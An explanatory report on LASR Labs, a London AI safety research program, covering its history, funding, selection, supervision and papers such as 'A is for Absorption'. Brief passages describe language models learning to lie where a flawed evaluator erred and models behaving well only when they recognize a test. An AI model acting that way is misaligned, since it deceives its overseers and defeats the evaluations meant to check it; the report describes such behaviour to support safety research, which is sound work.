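# How LASR Labs Works: Selection, Teams, Supervision and the Papers It Aims For

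## What LASR Labs is and how its format took shape

London AI Safety Research Labs, or LASR Labs, is a full-time, 13-week program in London for people who want to move into technical AI safety research. Participants work in teams of three or four, and each team writes an academic-style paper under the supervision of an experienced researcher, typically from an AI company, a government institute or a university. Arcadia Impact, a London charity, runs the program. LASR Labs is not connected to the UK government's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which is also called "LASR". The next round begins on January 11, 2027, and LASR Labs is offering each participant in that round £15,000 plus food, office space and flights.

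Technical AI safety researchers study how AI systems can go wrong and how to prevent it. They train and test models, examine what happens inside them and try out safeguards, whereas people in AI governance work on laws, standards and institutions. In 2023, for example, one of the program's teams trained language models with rewards from an evaluator that made systematic mistakes. The larger models learned to lie specifically in the cases the evaluator got wrong, according to AI Safety Hub, which ran the program at the time.

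In its call for summer 2025, LASR Labs (2025) described the risk it wants to reduce as "loss of control" to advanced AI, which means roughly that people could no longer correct or stop the systems they had built. In its call for summer 2026, LASR Labs (2026) wrote instead of existential risk, a broader term for threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Formally, that term also covers the deliberate use of AI to cause a catastrophe, but the program's topics have stayed closer to loss of control. LASR Labs lists evaluation, alignment (getting a model to have the aims its developers intend) and AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them). It also wants every project to address a concrete threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm.

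Participants work in person at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a separate charity with a shared office for AI safety researchers. LISA opened its research center in September 2023. Groups with desks there have included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, and several other training programs. LASR teams therefore spend their 13 weeks near possible employers and collaborators, and LASR Labs advertises the building's talks and social events as part of the program.

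### From AI Safety Hub to LASR Labs

The program started at AI Safety Hub, a new organization under Julia Karbing that aimed to bring more people into the field. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, recommended two grants totaling $203,959 for the organization's start-up costs and for contractors to work on AI safety projects. A further £37,359 was for a "Safety Labs" program, which would match students with mentors to research AI safety questions. Open Philanthropy's two-sentence note on that grant dates its earlier support to September 2022 and describes a mentoring scheme for students, with no mention of teams or a paper.

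In the summer of 2023, AI Safety Hub Labs, as the program was then called, put participants into five groups of three to five, each supervised by a more senior researcher, for 12 weeks of part-time or full-time work. Each group was to produce a preprint, a paper posted online without peer review, in the style of a machine learning conference or workshop. Nobody was paid, which AI Safety Hub attributed to "funding constraints".

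The organizers originally wanted to get people started in AI safety research, not to produce publications. They later wrote that the quality of the papers had been a pleasant surprise. By then, workshops had accepted three of the five. Drawing on that record, the next call for applicants (LASR Labs, 2024) opened with the promise of writing a technical paper and recommended the program to anyone hoping to publish in academia.

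That call, for summer 2024, was the first under the new name, and it described a more demanding program with no part-time option. Teams had four members, everyone worked at LISA, and the first of the 12 weeks went to studying and comparing possible projects. LISA had opened in September 2023, too late to host the summer 2023 groups. Pay mattered more under the new format than it had in 2023. A student or an engineer might fit unpaid part-time research around a degree or a job, but three months of full-time work in central London is much harder to manage without an income.

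Arcadia Impact also took over the program around this time. When the organization announced its change of name from the London EA Hub in about January 2024, its list of projects did not include the Labs program. When asked about LISA, Arcadia said the two organizations had no official connection and had never worked together on a project. In April, however, the contact for LASR applicants was "Erin", evidently Erin Robertson, Arcadia's co-director. By October, Arcadia had a grant that explicitly covered LASR Labs. The handover therefore most likely happened between January and April 2024, though it may have become formal only later in the year.

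Neither organization seems to have published a reason, but the circumstances suggest one. In November 2023 AI Safety Hub was looking for organizers and supervisors for its 2024 round. Two months later Arcadia was hiring a head of AI safety whose duties would include designing programs for more advanced students. Arcadia had people and wanted the kind of program that AI Safety Hub needed people to run. There was also some continuity of staff. Charlie Griffin posted the 2023 results for AI Safety Hub, and Griffin's list of posts also includes the first two LASR calls, from April and October 2024.

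### Length, pay and practical support

The format settled with the following round, in spring 2025, and has changed little since.

| Round | Dates | Length | Team size | Pay and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (as AI Safety Hub Labs) | Summer 2023 | 12 weeks, part- or full-time | 3–5 | Unpaid |
| Summer 2024 | July 1 – September 20, 2024 | 12 weeks | 4 | Travel expenses and weekday meals; no stipend in the announcement |
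| Spring 2025 | February 10 – May 9, 2025 | 13 weeks | 3–4 | £11,000, food, travel |
| Summer 2025 | July 28 – October 24, 2025 | 13 weeks | 3–4 | £11,000, food, travel |
| Winter 2026 | January – April 2026 | 13 weeks | 3–4 | £11,000, food, travel |
| Summer 2026 | July 20 – October 16, 2026 | 13 weeks | 3–4 | £11,000, food, travel |
| Winter 2027 | January 11 – April 9, 2027 | 13 weeks | 3–4 | £15,000, food, flights |

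In 2024, participants had one week to compare projects and 11 weeks to work on the paper. Since spring 2025, the program has lasted 13 weeks, with an opening "week 0" followed by 12 weeks on the paper. The added week went to research, so participants now spend as long on the paper as the whole 2023 program lasted.

The first stipend LASR Labs definitely offered was £11,000, for the spring 2025 cohort. It is unclear whether the summer 2024 cohort received one. The 2024 announcement offered travel expenses and free weekday lunches and dinners but did not mention a stipend, which an organization would normally advertise. But organizers sometimes find money after a call goes out, and LASR Labs did not present the 2025 stipend as new.

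Over 13 weeks, £11,000 comes to about £846 a week and £15,000 to about £1,154, a rise of 36 percent. The equivalent annual rates are £44,000 and £60,000. Escape the City's *Operations Associate* (2026) advertises an entry-level London job at Arcadia with a salary of £40,000 to £46,000. At the old rate, participants earned about as much per week as a new member of the charity's office staff. The new rate is well above that, and participants also get free food. However, the income stops after three months, and participants who leave a permanent job have no guarantee of another at the end.

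Past participants have ranged from undergraduates to engineers with a decade at Google. The sum is generous for a student, but a senior engineer would probably still take a large pay cut, even if a smaller one than before. LASR Labs gave no reason for the increase when it announced it.

LASR Labs has also increased its help for people from abroad. In 2024, participants without the right to work in the UK had to get their own visas, and LASR Labs offered only limited help, such as letters of recommendation. From spring 2025 it promised visa support, and in its 2026 call it specified the Government Authorised Exchange route, a UK scheme for temporary work and training placements. Because the program requires everyone to be in one office, this support widens the pool of possible applicants at least as much as the stipend does.

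### Arcadia Impact and its main funder

Arcadia came out of student organizing. Robertson had run an effective altruism group at the University of Bristol, and Joe Hardie, the other co-director, had started one at Sussex. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Their first projects were student groups at four London universities and a coworking space, which Open Philanthropy funded with two grants. Good Ventures' *London Effective Altruism Hub* dates the first, of $445,000, to November 2022, and Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact* lists a further £318,410 a year later. Arcadia's work has since come to center on AI safety, though it also runs a program for professionals moving into AI governance and supports several smaller projects. The Charity Commission's *Arcadia Impact* entry dates its registration as a charity to February 27, 2025, after the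 first round with a stipend had begun.

Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of £230,010 to LASR Labs, to support what it called an AI safety fellowship program. The grant notice is undated, but it uses the name LASR Labs, which suggests the grant was made around the time of the renaming or later, probably in 2024. Arcadia as a whole later received £1,256,600 (about $1.64 million) for the coworking office, the student groups and AI safety projects. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* names LASR Labs among those projects, and Good Ventures' *Arcadia Impact* dates the award to October 2024. Neither breaks the sum down by project, so LASR Labs' share is not public.

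Arcadia counted 39 LASR participants in 2025. If each drew the full £11,000 stipend, the total was roughly £429,000, before any spending on food, flights, desks or staff. In an interview with Gergő Gaspar, apparently from mid-2025, Hardie put Arcadia's core budget at about $1.6 million. At the exchange rate of the October 2024 grant, stipends would make up about a third of that. Raising the stipend to £15,000 adds about £80,000 to the cost of each round, assuming cohorts of about 20.

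The core budget is also almost exactly the size of the October 2024 grant. The grant may have covered a different period, so the match is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what Hardie told Gaspar about the charity's finances. Open Philanthropy had sometimes given Arcadia less than it asked for but had never turned it down outright. Hardie called the experience very positive, and said the main drawback was relying too much on one funder, which might change its priorities or pull out. Arcadia wanted other funders but was struggling to find them.

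Open Philanthropy funds both Arcadia and LISA, which houses LASR Labs. It recommended £1,268,000 in general support for LISA, on top of earlier support in July 2024. If it withdrew its funding, LASR Labs could lose both its stipends and its office. The 2023 round ran without pay, so the program could perhaps survive in some form, but a full-time cohort in central London would be hard to sustain.

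By spring 2026, Arcadia had secured one other substantial source of funding, a grant from the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, to hire seven to nine researchers for a year. The grant makes the charity less dependent on one funder, but it pays for a separate research team, not for LASR participants. It also helps to explain how quickly Arcadia has grown. In the interview, Hardie counted seven full-time staff, two of whom, including Robertson, worked mainly on LASR Labs. By the time Robertson left, Arcadia had more than 20 employees.

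She left for the funder, Coefficient Giving, joining in May 2026 as an associate program officer for technical AI safety, according to its staff profile *Erin Robertson*. The grants to Arcadia came from a different team, which handles capacity building, so her new job does not necessarily give her any say over her old charity's applications. But Coefficient Giving now employs the person who ran LASR Labs through its formative rounds, so if it renews its support, outsiders will have less reason to treat the decision as an independent judgment of the program.

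## How participants are chosen, matched to projects and supervised

Applicants to LASR Labs submit a CV and a few written answers, then take a compulsory coding test and finally have an interview. Hardie described these steps to Gaspar just after applications had closed for a round that attracted about 500. This was almost certainly the summer 2025 round, which had a deadline of April 26, because Hardie was still waiting for most of the papers from the spring round. At the time, Arcadia was still reviewing applications almost entirely by hand, without language models, and had brought in contractors to help LASR Labs with the first stage.

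LASR Labs does not publish an admission rate. If the two rounds of 2025 split that year's 39 participants equally, each had 19 or 20, which is about 3.9 percent of 500 applicants. The summer round may have been larger, because the totals in Arcadia's advertisement on Escape the City suggest that it produced about six of the year's nine papers. If it also had two-thirds of the participants, it had 26, or 5.2 percent of applicants. Roughly one applicant in 20 to 25 therefore took part. The share who received offers would be higher if some people turned them down.

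Applications for the round that starts in January 2027 closed on September 20, and LASR Labs planned to send offers in November. That gives successful applicants six to ten weeks to give notice at a job, arrange a visa and move to London, compared with one month in 2024.

### Skills and backgrounds

LASR Labs looks for technical ability, research ability and communication skills. It rewrote its description of all three between its last call of 2024 and its call for summer 2025.

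| Skill | Both 2024 calls | Calls since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Strong quantitative skills and at least some machine learning experience | Machine learning engineering experience and strong quantitative skills |
| Research | Called "practicality": willingness to experiment, iterate and get on with the work under uncertainty | Called "research ability": the same willingness, plus the ability to develop a theory of change for a project |
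| Communication | Explaining results and their implications clearly; open reasoning | Much the same |

The technical bar seems to have risen from some machine learning experience, which a university course might provide, to engineering experience, which suggests that the applicant has built and debugged real systems. The research criterion also became broader. Applicants now need to be able to carry out a project and to explain why it would matter through a theory of change, which is the steps by which an activity is supposed to produce its intended effect. Years of experience became less important, since in April 2024 LASR Labs expected that successful applicants might have spent "a few years in industry", but by October it had dropped the reference to years.

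LASR Labs refers applicants to Ethan Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* for more detail, and says the guide reflects how it measures technical and research ability. Perez, an alignment researcher, wrote it for his own collaborators and roughly weighted what makes them successful. Getting ideas to work quickly accounts for 70 percent, with 45 for speed of implementation and 25 for the ability to find out why something is failing and fix it. A collaborator who does really well on speed can discuss an idea one day and report the next day whether it worked. Choosing a project's direction accounts for 20 percent, split evenly between day-to-day decisions and larger decisions about what is worth pursuing. Clear communication accounts for 5 percent, and the rest covers qualities such as being a good teammate.

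Perez puts more weight on execution when a collaborator is new to research, because he usually sets the direction himself. He thinks most people can become good at these skills with 6 to 18 months of practice, and recalls being slow at implementation about six months into his own research. A 13-week program is too short for that much practice, which is a reason to select people who can already build things quickly.

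The guide only partly fits LASR Labs, though. Perez's weights apply to experimental work on language models. He explicitly excludes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which is one of the program's regular topics. His practical advice also leaves out how to choose a project, which he considers important but separate, and LASR Labs spends all of week 0 on that.

LASR Labs has no fixed experience requirement. Besides the undergraduates and the Google engineers, it has admitted people with PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety. But Hardie told Gaspar that most participants were "somewhat more experienced", generally with a background in AI research, and already understood AI safety fairly well. Many had joined a reading group such as AGI Safety Fundamentals. Hardie thought this might be because LASR Labs' advertising tended to reach people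 who were already thinking about AI safety. LASR Labs has also advertised to machine learning researchers more generally. In March 2026, Tamkeen Nawab posted *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list.

Arcadia used a different kind of test in 2026 to hire researchers for its own alignment team, which UK AISI's Alignment Project funds. Andrew Draganov, who led the hiring, wrote about it with Robertson in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (2026). Arcadia paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours on a research proposal, which it graded anonymously. Applicants had to identify a gap in AI safety research and explain how they would approach it and share the results. Draganov felt this was close to what research involves now that researchers have coding agents like Anthropic's Claude Code. He found the proposals and references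 most useful for judging research ability, and used interviews mostly to see whether a person would fit the team.

A coding test shows whether applicants can carry out an idea, but not whether they can come up with one, as a proposal does. LASR Labs has some reason to prefer the coding test, since it gives participants candidate projects and a supervisor. Paying for proposals could also be expensive, because LASR Labs has far more applicants and 50 proposals cost about $10,000. But a coding test becomes less informative as AI agents do more of the programming. LASR Labs has not said what its "skills assessment" now contains, so it may already have changed the test that Hardie described.

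### Week 0 and research taste

Successful applicants start the program without a project or a team. In week 0 they study the candidate projects, learn about the research agendas behind them and assess how each could be useful. At the end of the week they say which projects they prefer, and LASR Labs puts them into teams. It has not published how it weighs those preferences against other considerations, such as each team's mix of skills. LASR Labs says every participant in 2023 got one of their top-rated projects, but it has not said the same about later rounds.

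Participants have more influence over the research when they have more projects to choose from. LASR Labs planned to present about 12 projects in summer 2024, and that cohort produced five papers. If all 12 were presented in week 0, more than half ended up without a team, and participants' preferences helped decide which research took place. Since October 2024, LASR Labs has promised only "a handful" of projects. A cohort of about 20 makes five or six teams, so participants may have few projects to reject. They can still influence which project they work on, but staff and supervisors have probably already decided most of what the cohort will study.

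LASR Labs devotes a week to this because two equally well-executed projects "can differ enormously in how much they matter". Research taste is the ability to judge which questions are worth working on before the results are in. LASR Labs says hiring managers at AI safety organizations cite it as one of the most important skills they look for. It is hard to learn because a researcher may need months to discover that a question was not worth asking, and rarely finds out what the alternatives would have produced.

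One week is not enough to teach research taste, and LASR Labs tells applicants that learning to recognize promising projects often takes many years. It is also unclear how much anyone can learn by comparing proposals on paper. In an interview with Henry Sleight published as *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez said he did not think his intuitions about alignment were particularly strong. He takes an area that other people consider important, sees whether he can make progress and goes ahead. If experienced researchers learn what is promising partly by trying things, a week of reading and discussion can teach only part of the skill.

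*How we spent our first two weeks as an independent AI safety research group* describes a similar experience at a new group that set aside time to choose its own projects. Its members concluded that they had probably kept too many projects open for too long and had not run enough experiments to narrow them down. They were fairly happy with their choices, but still unsure how to divide their time between discussing projects and starting work. LASR participants have half as long to choose, but someone else has already drawn up their list of projects.

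In Week 0, participants can more realistically learn what to ask about a project, such as which threat it addresses and who would use the result. They then spend 12 weeks seeing how one choice of project turns out, while making many smaller decisions about which experiment to run next. LASR Labs could measure any improvement in their judgment of projects by having them rank unfamiliar ones before and after the program and comparing their rankings with those of experienced researchers. It does not seem to have published such a comparison.

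### Supervisors and research areas

In its most recent call, LASR Labs named nine supervisors from the two rounds of 2026. Six of them work at UK AISI or Google DeepMind.

| Institution | Supervisors |
|---|---|
| UK AISI | David Africa (alignment), Magda Dubois (science of evaluations), Satvik Golechha (model transparency) |
| Google DeepMind | Callum McDougall, Bartosz Cywinski, Stefan Heimersheim (also at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit) |
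| Apollo Research | Felix Hofstatter |
| University of Cambridge and Anthropic | Dmitrii Krasheninnikov |
| Arcadia Impact | Andrew Draganov |

An earlier LASR Labs list, for winter 2026 only, also included Kola Ayonrinde, Noah Siegel and Robert Kirk. Africa, Heimersheim and Krasheninnikov are on both lists. Draganov was a participant when Arcadia was applying for funding to start its alignment team, so he became a supervisor within about a year.

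The research areas for 2026 included:

- mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a model's internal computations produce its behavior;
- evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it;
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw so that they can study it;
- training dynamics, or how a model's abilities and tendencies develop during training;
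- chain-of-thought faithfulness, the question of whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects what actually led to its answer;
- constitutional AI, a way of training a model with a written set of principles.

Some teams use white-box methods, which require access to a model's internals, while others use black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs.

A cohort's research topics depend largely on which supervisors LASR Labs can recruit. When it listed only the winter 2026 supervisors, their topics included chain-of-thought faithfulness. By the next call it had added six names, and constitutional AI had replaced chain-of-thought faithfulness on the list. LASR Labs also has its own preferences, and in 2024 it told potential supervisors that it was especially interested in automated interpretability, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot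 easily check), tests of dangerous capabilities and AI control.

Projects also need a concrete threat model, which narrows the choice. A project on evaluation awareness meets this requirement easily, since a dangerous model could pass its safety tests by behaving well whenever it recognized that it was being tested. A general study of how models learn would need a longer argument to meet it. Some of the 2023 projects were on theoretical topics, such as the theory of alignment in reinforcement learning, and would probably be harder to justify under the current requirement.

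Applicants usually don't know for certain who the supervisors will be, because LASR Labs tends to announce them after the application deadline. For spring 2025, for example, applications closed on October 27 and LASR Labs planned to name the supervisors by early December. Applying in order to work with a particular researcher is therefore a considerable risk.

### What supervisors and staff do

The supervisor guides the research, and the participants run the experiments and write the paper. LASR staff find supervisors, run week 0, organize talks and workshops, offer career coaching and keep teams accountable for their progress. In 2024, all of the support except accountability was optional.

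The technical help that LASR Labs gives participants has changed. In April 2024 it offered machine learning lessons and pair programming, in which two people write code together. A year later it had replaced these with workshops on writing, engineering and research, and in 2026 it added guidance on automating research workflows. It now also describes the program as a good choice for people who want to learn to do research with AI tools. Together with the higher bar for admission, these changes suggest that LASR Labs increasingly expects participants to know how to program already but to need help using AI effectively.

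LASR Labs does not publish how often supervisors meet their teams. The best public evidence comes from summer 2024 participants, whom LASR Labs quoted in its next call for applications. One described a supervisor who was "very hands-on and made sure that we succeeded", and another praised the staff for finding excellent mentors with well-scoped projects. Participants rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 9.25 out of 10 on average. These are good signs, but LASR Labs chose the quotations for an advertisement, and they are a poor guide to what a team with a busier supervisor could expect.

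### A shared project or individual mentoring

LASR Labs recommends four similar programs to its applicants: MATS, PIBBSS, Pivotal and ERA. Pivotal also runs at LISA, and PIBBSS researchers have worked there. ERA differs from LASR Labs mainly in its goal. In its welcome document for participants, ERA says it is trying "to build the best people", whereas LASR Labs organizes everything around getting a paper written and submitted. LASR Labs also contrasts itself with programs based on individual mentorship, and MATS is a large program of that kind.

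MATS runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, each fellow has an independent research project guided by one or more mentors, though some fellows collaborate. Fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus more frequent messages. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with strategy and getting past obstacles.

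Applicants to MATS have much more say over their topic. They apply to specific streams, each with its own mentors and research agenda, and MATS matches them using both their own rankings and the mentors' rankings of them. MATS also tests applicants to its empirical track on research taste and technical implementation, with a coding assessment that takes three to five hours. It therefore selects partly for research taste, which LASR Labs mainly hopes to develop in its participants.

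The main advantage of a team is that it can do more work. Three or four people working full-time for 12 weeks provide 36 to 48 person-weeks, compared with 12 for a MATS fellow working alone. They can run more experiments, check each other's code and look for mundane explanations of a surprising result before they publish it. LASR Labs argues that this allows a higher level of rigor. Coordination takes some of the extra time, so a team of four will not get four times as much done. But a newcomer who is stuck can ask a teammate, and it is harder to let a project drift when colleagues depend on it.

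Teams also make better use of supervisors' time, since a supervisor with one hour a week can support four people instead of one. Experienced researchers are scarce in AI safety, so this matters to the field as a whole. But each participant gets less individual attention and has to learn more from teammates, which works well only if somebody on the team already knows how to do the work.

Team members also share credit. LASR Labs offers participants a published result as evidence that they can do research, but a paper with four junior authors does not show an employer who had the main idea or wrote most of the code. A supervisor who knows the team well can explain who did what in a reference. A poor choice of project also does more harm when people work in teams, because it takes up the whole program for three or four of them.

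The team format seems best for someone who can already program well but has not yet settled on a research area or question. Someone with a clear question, or with a particular mentor in mind, has good reason to prefer MATS. MATS fellows can also apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, which gives them more time if a project goes well. In recent cohorts, about 80 percent of those who applied got one.

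LASR Labs advertises no such extension, so teams have to plan around the 12 weeks. Perez estimates that writing a paper usually takes two to four weeks or more, and that first-time authors should expect the longer end, partly because they discover missing experiments as they write. A new team therefore has about eight weeks to get its main results.

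## What counts as success for a team: the paper

After week 0, each team has 12 weeks to write and submit an AI safety paper. It can be a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper, and these get very different amounts of scrutiny.

Preprints get the least scrutiny. Moderators at arXiv, the server where most machine learning preprints appear, check that a paper is on topic and looks like research, but they don't test its claims. Workshops usually send papers to a few reviewers and welcome short papers and unfinished work. Many also let authors publish a longer version elsewhere. At a main conference, reviewers read the full paper and the authors respond to their criticisms before the organizers decide whether to accept it. NeurIPS, one of the field's three leading conferences along with ICML and ICLR, accepts roughly a quarter of submissions.

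A team controls whether it submits a paper but not whether reviewers accept it, and it often learns the outcome long after the round ends. The spring 2025 round ended on May 9, and NeurIPS decisions for that year came out in September (University of Central Florida, 2025). In October 2024, LASR Labs could report only that every team from that summer had submitted a paper. By the following April, it could add that NeurIPS workshops had accepted all five.

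### The publication record

| Round | Papers | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (as AI Safety Hub Labs) | 5 | Four accepted, at NeurIPS workshops or ICLR |
| Summer 2024 | 5 | All accepted at NeurIPS workshops; one later in the main conference |
| Spring 2025 | Probably 4 | Half accepted at NeurIPS |
| Summer 2025 | 5 or 6 | No acceptance rate in LASR Labs' calls |
| Winter 2026 | Not announced | At least one preprint |
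| Summer 2026 | Not announced | Round ended October 16 |

AI Safety Hub first reported three acceptances for 2023, when two papers were still under review. LASR Labs later counted four and mentioned ICLR, so one of those two papers was presumably accepted there.

In its latest call, LASR Labs advertised three papers in the main NeurIPS 2025 conference, including one oral presentation, and a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop, without naming any of the papers. The oral was *A is for Absorption*, which NeurIPS lists under *Oral 4A Language Model 2* for December 4, 2025. A team from the summer 2024 round wrote it, but in March 2026 Nawab credited it to the spring 2025 cohort, along with a 50 percent acceptance rate at NeurIPS. The call for summer 2026 mentioned the rate and the oral together, without saying that they belonged to different cohorts.

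The 50 percent figure is still plausible. If the spring cohort wrote four papers and NeurIPS accepted two, those two and *A is for Absorption* make three accepted papers. Arcadia's totals for 2025 imply that the cohort wrote about three papers, which is close to four. But if LASR Labs also counted the 2024 paper toward the spring cohort's rate, the rate is too high.

One of the spring papers is *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), whom Dmitrii Krasheninnikov supervised. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm. On realistic data unlike the training data, the probes averaged above 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, according to the abstract of McKenzie's talk at an ICML workshop in July 2025. The team found that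 the probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models doing the same job and used much less computation. This is probably the paper that won the best paper award, although the ICML program lists it only as a contributed talk.

At least one paper from the 2026 rounds is out. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Andrzej Szablewski and four co-authors tested whether model organisms are good stand-ins for models that develop flaws on their own. They used seven training methods to plant harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 54 small models. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), their results cast serious doubt on using current model organisms to judge interpretability tools. The paper almost certainly came from the winter cohort, because it was published in July 2026, the month the summer round began, and one author, Stefan Heimersheim,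 supervised in the winter round.

In August, the same five people (Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues) published a follow-up, *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*. They studied "oracles", which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Oracles often missed a quirk if they had been built from a model that already had it. In one test on models fixated on submarines, an oracle with the same fixation scored about 0.03 for detection, while the other two oracles scored about 0.7. This could matter in practice because some flaws emerge early in training, which would leave developers without a clean model to build the oracle from.

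### A worked example: *A is for Absorption*

Joseph Bloom of Decode Research supervised *A is for Absorption*, according to the team's summary. Four participants, David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith, Tomáš Dulka and Hardik Bhatnagar, contributed equally. Satvik Golechha, now a LASR supervisor, was also an author.

The paper is about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool for interpreting a model's internal activity. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers, but the model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so the directions overlap and a single neuron is hard to interpret. An SAE is a second network trained to separate the concepts. It rewrites the model's activity as a combination of "latents", each with its own direction, and then reconstructs the original activity from them. Training penalizes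 the SAE both for inaccurate reconstruction and for using too many latents at once.

Ideally, each latent then represents one concept that people can understand. A safety team could, for example, monitor the latent that represents deception and investigate whenever it became active. But that works only if the latent is active every time the model is deceptive.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested this with a much simpler concept, the first letter of a word. They knew every word's first letter, so they could count exactly how often a latent missed a word. They asked Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to name first letters, then compared the SAE latents that seemed to track each letter with simple probes trained on labeled examples. The latents varied widely in quality, and no SAE did as well as the probes.

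One latent seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means being active on every S-word and no other words. But it was not active on the word "short", where a second latent specific to that word was active instead. The second latent pointed about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with S" direction but was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter.

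To check that the model was using this information, the authors switched off the second latent, and the model's preference for S over other letters dropped sharply. After they removed only the "starts with S" component from that latent, switching it off had no significant effect. The latent for "short" had therefore taken over representing the first letter, an effect the authors call feature absorption.

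This happens because training pushes the SAE to use few latents. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles. With a separate latent for each, a common penalty on total activity is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing in the combined direction can reconstruct the same activity with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its penalty by keeping a "starts with S" latent for other words and turning it off for "short".

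An experiment on artificial data with four known concepts confirmed this. When the concepts appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one concept appeared only alongside a second, broader one, the latent for the broader concept stopped responding whenever the narrower one was present.

To see how common the problem was, they divided the number of absorptions by the number of cases the probe got right:

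absorption rate = absorptions ÷ correct probe detections

They counted a case as absorption only if all the usual latents for a letter were inactive and a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption still occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those that used fewer latents at a time. Adjusting these settings helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

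Their count probably understates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has moved the information about the letter elsewhere. The experiments on real models covered only spelling, so they do not show how often a latent for deception would fail. But they show that a latent can look reliable in most examples and still miss cases for no obvious reason, which is a serious weakness in a safety monitor.

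*A Is for Absorption* went online in September 2024, the month the round ended, and then appeared at a NeurIPS workshop on interpretable AI. At that point, its authors suspected that overlapping concepts caused absorption but had not proved it. They demonstrated this cause with artificial data in a follow-up post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, and the conference version includes both such experiments and a proof. The team discovered the problem during the program, but some of the work in the NeurIPS oral, which took place more than 14 months after the round ended, was done later.

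Other researchers worked on the problem. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction (ft. absorption)*, which came out of the winter 2024–25 round of MATS, derived the effect mathematically for a simplified SAE and discussed efforts to fix it. The LASR team had already fixed the problem in the artificial setting by making the SAE use the same weights to detect a concept and to reconstruct it. The conference paper still leaves a general solution to future work.

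### Does aiming for a paper lead to useful research?

A deadline makes a team stop exploring and decide what it can show. A public paper lets other people check the work. Chanin and colleagues mostly used a public model and public SAEs, so a skeptic could repeat the work without access to an AI company. Review adds the judgment of people outside the program, although at a workshop this may add little. The five workshop acceptances in 2024 suggest competent work, but they are little evidence of whether the findings were important.

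The same deadline rules out some questions. First letters made a good subject because the team could score the answers automatically. Deception matters more for safety, but it is much harder to label, and a team could spend most of the 12 weeks deciding what counts as deception. Short projects also favor small models, which take little compute to train and are quick to test. One 2024 team studied GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the models in *The Model Organism Lottery* had about a billion parameters. It is uncertain how well findings from small models carry over to the systems that pose the greatest risks.

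Another danger is that teams and supervisors prefer questions that reviewers find interesting. At least three of the five papers from summer 2024 were on interpretability, a field in which researchers are arguing about this problem. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad and colleagues want practical usefulness to be a core objective of the field, though they still see a place for exploratory work. In a companion piece, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), they propose judging research by the decisions and improvements it makes possible outside the field. ICML accepted *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, so at least some reviewers are open to the criticism.

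Stephen Casper, a policy researcher at Harvard Kennedy School, takes a harsher view. *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* (2026), a post by an interpretability researcher who had talked to him, reports that he considers mechanistic interpretability one of the least effective routes to AI safety. The complaint is that too many papers find a correlation, or an internal direction associated with cheating, and stop there.

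The best-known LASR papers hold up fairly well against this criticism. McKenzie and colleagues built a monitor that needs little compute and that a developer could try. *A is for Absorption* gives developers a reason not to rely on a single SAE latent to catch dangerous behavior. But LASR Labs and conference reviewers singled these papers out, so they may not be typical.

LASR Labs' answer is to put more emphasis on choosing the question, which its latest call describes as part of the research and often the part with the most leverage. That is a good answer for week 0. The goal also leaves teams some freedom, because a preprint counts as success whether or not reviewers accept the paper.

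However, participants choose from a list of projects that someone has already judged feasible in 12 weeks. When LASR Labs advertises its research, it cites paper acceptances, an oral presentation and an award, not cases where a developer or a government used the results. Choosing carefully in week 0 can remove weak projects from the list, but won't add an important one that was left off because it was too long or too hard to publish.

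For a first project, this is probably an acceptable trade if the team can find a small, testable part of an important question. Chanin and colleagues did that by using spelling to test a tool that others hoped to use on deception. Problems that can't be divided this way need researchers with more time.

### What a paper proves when AI does much of the work

A team can meet the goal with a preprint alone, but a preprint is weaker evidence of research ability than it was in 2023, because AI has made papers much easier to produce. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 that September. The limit hardly affects a LASR team, which writes one paper in three months.

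AI agents can already do much of the technical work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. One of these researchers was David Africa, a LASR supervisor.

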